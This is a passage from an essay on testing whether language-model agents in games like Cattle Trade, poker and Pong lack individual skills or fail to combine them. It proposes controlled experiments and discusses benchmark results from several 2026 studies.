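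But the program might supply more than bidding skill. If TrackerAgent placed the bids, the model would also benefit from TrackerAgent's memory. EconomyAgent's spending limit would save money for challenges, so the program would also do some of the combining.

Testing the model with two bidding programs would give a clearer answer. The first would bid up to a card's value in the current auction. The second would do the same, except that it would lower its limit when a challenge is likely. If the model improved equally with both, it had been bad at bidding. If it improved only with the second, it had been failing to connect its bids with later challenges.

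A bad result would be harder to interpret. The program and the model could both be competent and still do badly together, for example if the program spent coins that the model was saving for a challenge.

This experiment is still only a proposal for Cattle Trade. The most similar existing test is a small one in programming. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attempts at ten programming problems passed. The pass rate was 6.5% with no help, 41.2% with an outline of the steps, and 88.8% with the outline and working code for the parts. Attempts therefore usually succeeded in combining the parts when these were supplied. Ten problems are too few to generalise from, and the parts of a program don't draw on the same money, as the skills in Cattle Trade do.

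### One missing fact supplied

The fourth experiment would leave every decision to the model but give it a fact it may have lost track of. In Cattle Trade, the obvious choice is how much money each rival has. If a model played much better with these totals in its prompt, it had been losing because of memory or arithmetic errors. If it played no better, it either already knew the totals or couldn't use them.

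As in TERMS-Bench, one version should give the agent the best estimate of the amounts that a careful player could make, and another should give the true amounts. Only an improvement with the estimate would point to poor record-keeping, because the true amounts include payments that are hidden from other players and that even careful records could miss.

Printing the totals also reminds the model that its rivals' money matters. A control group could receive totals copied from a different game, to separate the effect of the reminder from that of the information. If the copied totals helped as much as the real ones, the model had needed the reminder rather than the information. If they made it play worse, it was evidently using the numbers.

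Nobody has reported such a test for Cattle Trade. To detect a rise in win rate from 25% to 35%, it would normally need about 330 games per condition, or about 1,300 across the ordinary prompt, the two kinds of totals and the control. That is more than five times as many as Müller and Müller ran, though replaying the same decks in each condition could reduce the number.

Wang and colleagues ran a careful version of this experiment in mathematics. A strong model divided each of 354 problems into intermediate steps with known answers. Six other models then attempted the problems with no help, with a list of the steps, and with the list and the answers. They also attempted each step separately. One of the models went through these controls as well:

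| Help | Problems solved, out of 354 |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Steps from a different problem | 78 |
| General advice to divide the problem into steps | 96 |
| Correct steps | 123 |
| Correct steps with wrong answers | 119 |
| Correct steps with correct answers | 140 |

Steps from the wrong problem made the model do worse, so a longer prompt didn't help by itself. The correct steps helped even when paired with wrong answers, and correct answers helped further. Without the controls, a reader could easily have credited the answers with the whole improvement from 96 to 140.

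Depending on the model, 33% to 48% of the problems were ones where it could solve every step separately but never solved the whole problem, even when given the answers to those steps. The range falls to 24% to 37% after removing problems with possible grading errors. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight attempts but failed the whole problem all eight times, even when given both answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved it six times out of eight.

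Wang and colleagues selected problems where a small model could solve the steps but not the whole, so these percentages don't describe mathematics in general. They also couldn't test the final step separately, because its answer is the answer to the problem. That step may need difficult algebra, so a model that fails there may lack a skill.

The same question arises in trading. Suppose the café owner knows what the machine is worth to her and what she can expect to gain on the grinder, but can't work out when to stop bidding. She has failed to combine two facts, but we could equally say that she lacks the skill of setting a limit, which someone could teach her and test separately. The distinction between a missing skill and a failure to combine skills is still useful, because practice at ordinary auctions or at haggling wouldn't fix her problem.

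### When a model doesn't follow its own strategy

An agent can also have the relevant knowledge and fail to act on it. In the rising-price auctions, GPT-5-mini described the best strategy but never completed the procedure. GAMEBoT reports similar failures in poker. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated their chances of winning fairly well but often folded too early, sometimes when staying in was free, even though their prompt warned them against it.

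In a sample hand, Gemini 1.5 Pro needed to pay 2 chips to compete for a pot of 6. Ignoring later bets, it would break even by winning 25% of the time. It wrote that the odds were slightly in its favour, then folded because its hand was weak. Failing to act on its own calculation resembles a failure to combine skills within a single decision, but it could also be plain caution, which would make the model lose money at poker even if it connected its decisions well.

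The game software can also cause poor results despite a high skill score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored a nearly perfect 0.97 at predicting where the ball would go in Pong, but its game results were mediocre. It kept trying to centre its paddle on the ball, despite instructions in the prompt to use the paddle's corner. The software skips frames, so exact centring was sometimes impossible, and the paddle moved back and forth until the ball went past.

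Checking whether an agent's messages match its plan can miss these failures. In SPIN-Bench, at least 98% of each model's messages matched its written negotiating strategy. This check only compares the model's statements with each other, so a model could pass and still move its armies somewhere other than where it said it would.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, score actions, reasoning and communication separately. Eleven models and 50 people played 24 games in which the players' interests partly conflict, with and without communication. Many of the games come from behavioural economics, but they are separate games, so overspending in one doesn't leave less money for the next. These are some of the average scores on the hardest level, where players have private information and rely heavily on language:

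| Model | Actions | Reasoning | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 81.5 | 90.0 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 70.5 | 69.8 | 66.0 |

The three models with the best reasoning scores communicated poorly. Xie and colleagues call this pattern "overthink-undercommunicate" and say that such models often fail to turn their reasoning into effective communication. But a model that is simply bad at writing messages would get the same scores.

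The action scores give little sign of a separate problem with combining reasoning and communication. For each of the 11 models, a weighted sum of the scores for those two skills is within about one point of the action score. If some models had special trouble using their reasoning when they communicated, their action scores should fall clearly below that sum. This comparison would miss a problem that all the models shared, though, because the weights come from the same models.

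The scores are also open to question. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the reasoning while competing in the games, and a judge may favour reasoning like its own. All three scores also come from the same games, so they aren't independent tests of separate skills. A more direct test would give GPT-5 pro a finished plan and ask it only to write the message. If the message was still poor, the model would lack a communication skill. If it was good, the problem would be turning its own reasoning into a message to the other players.
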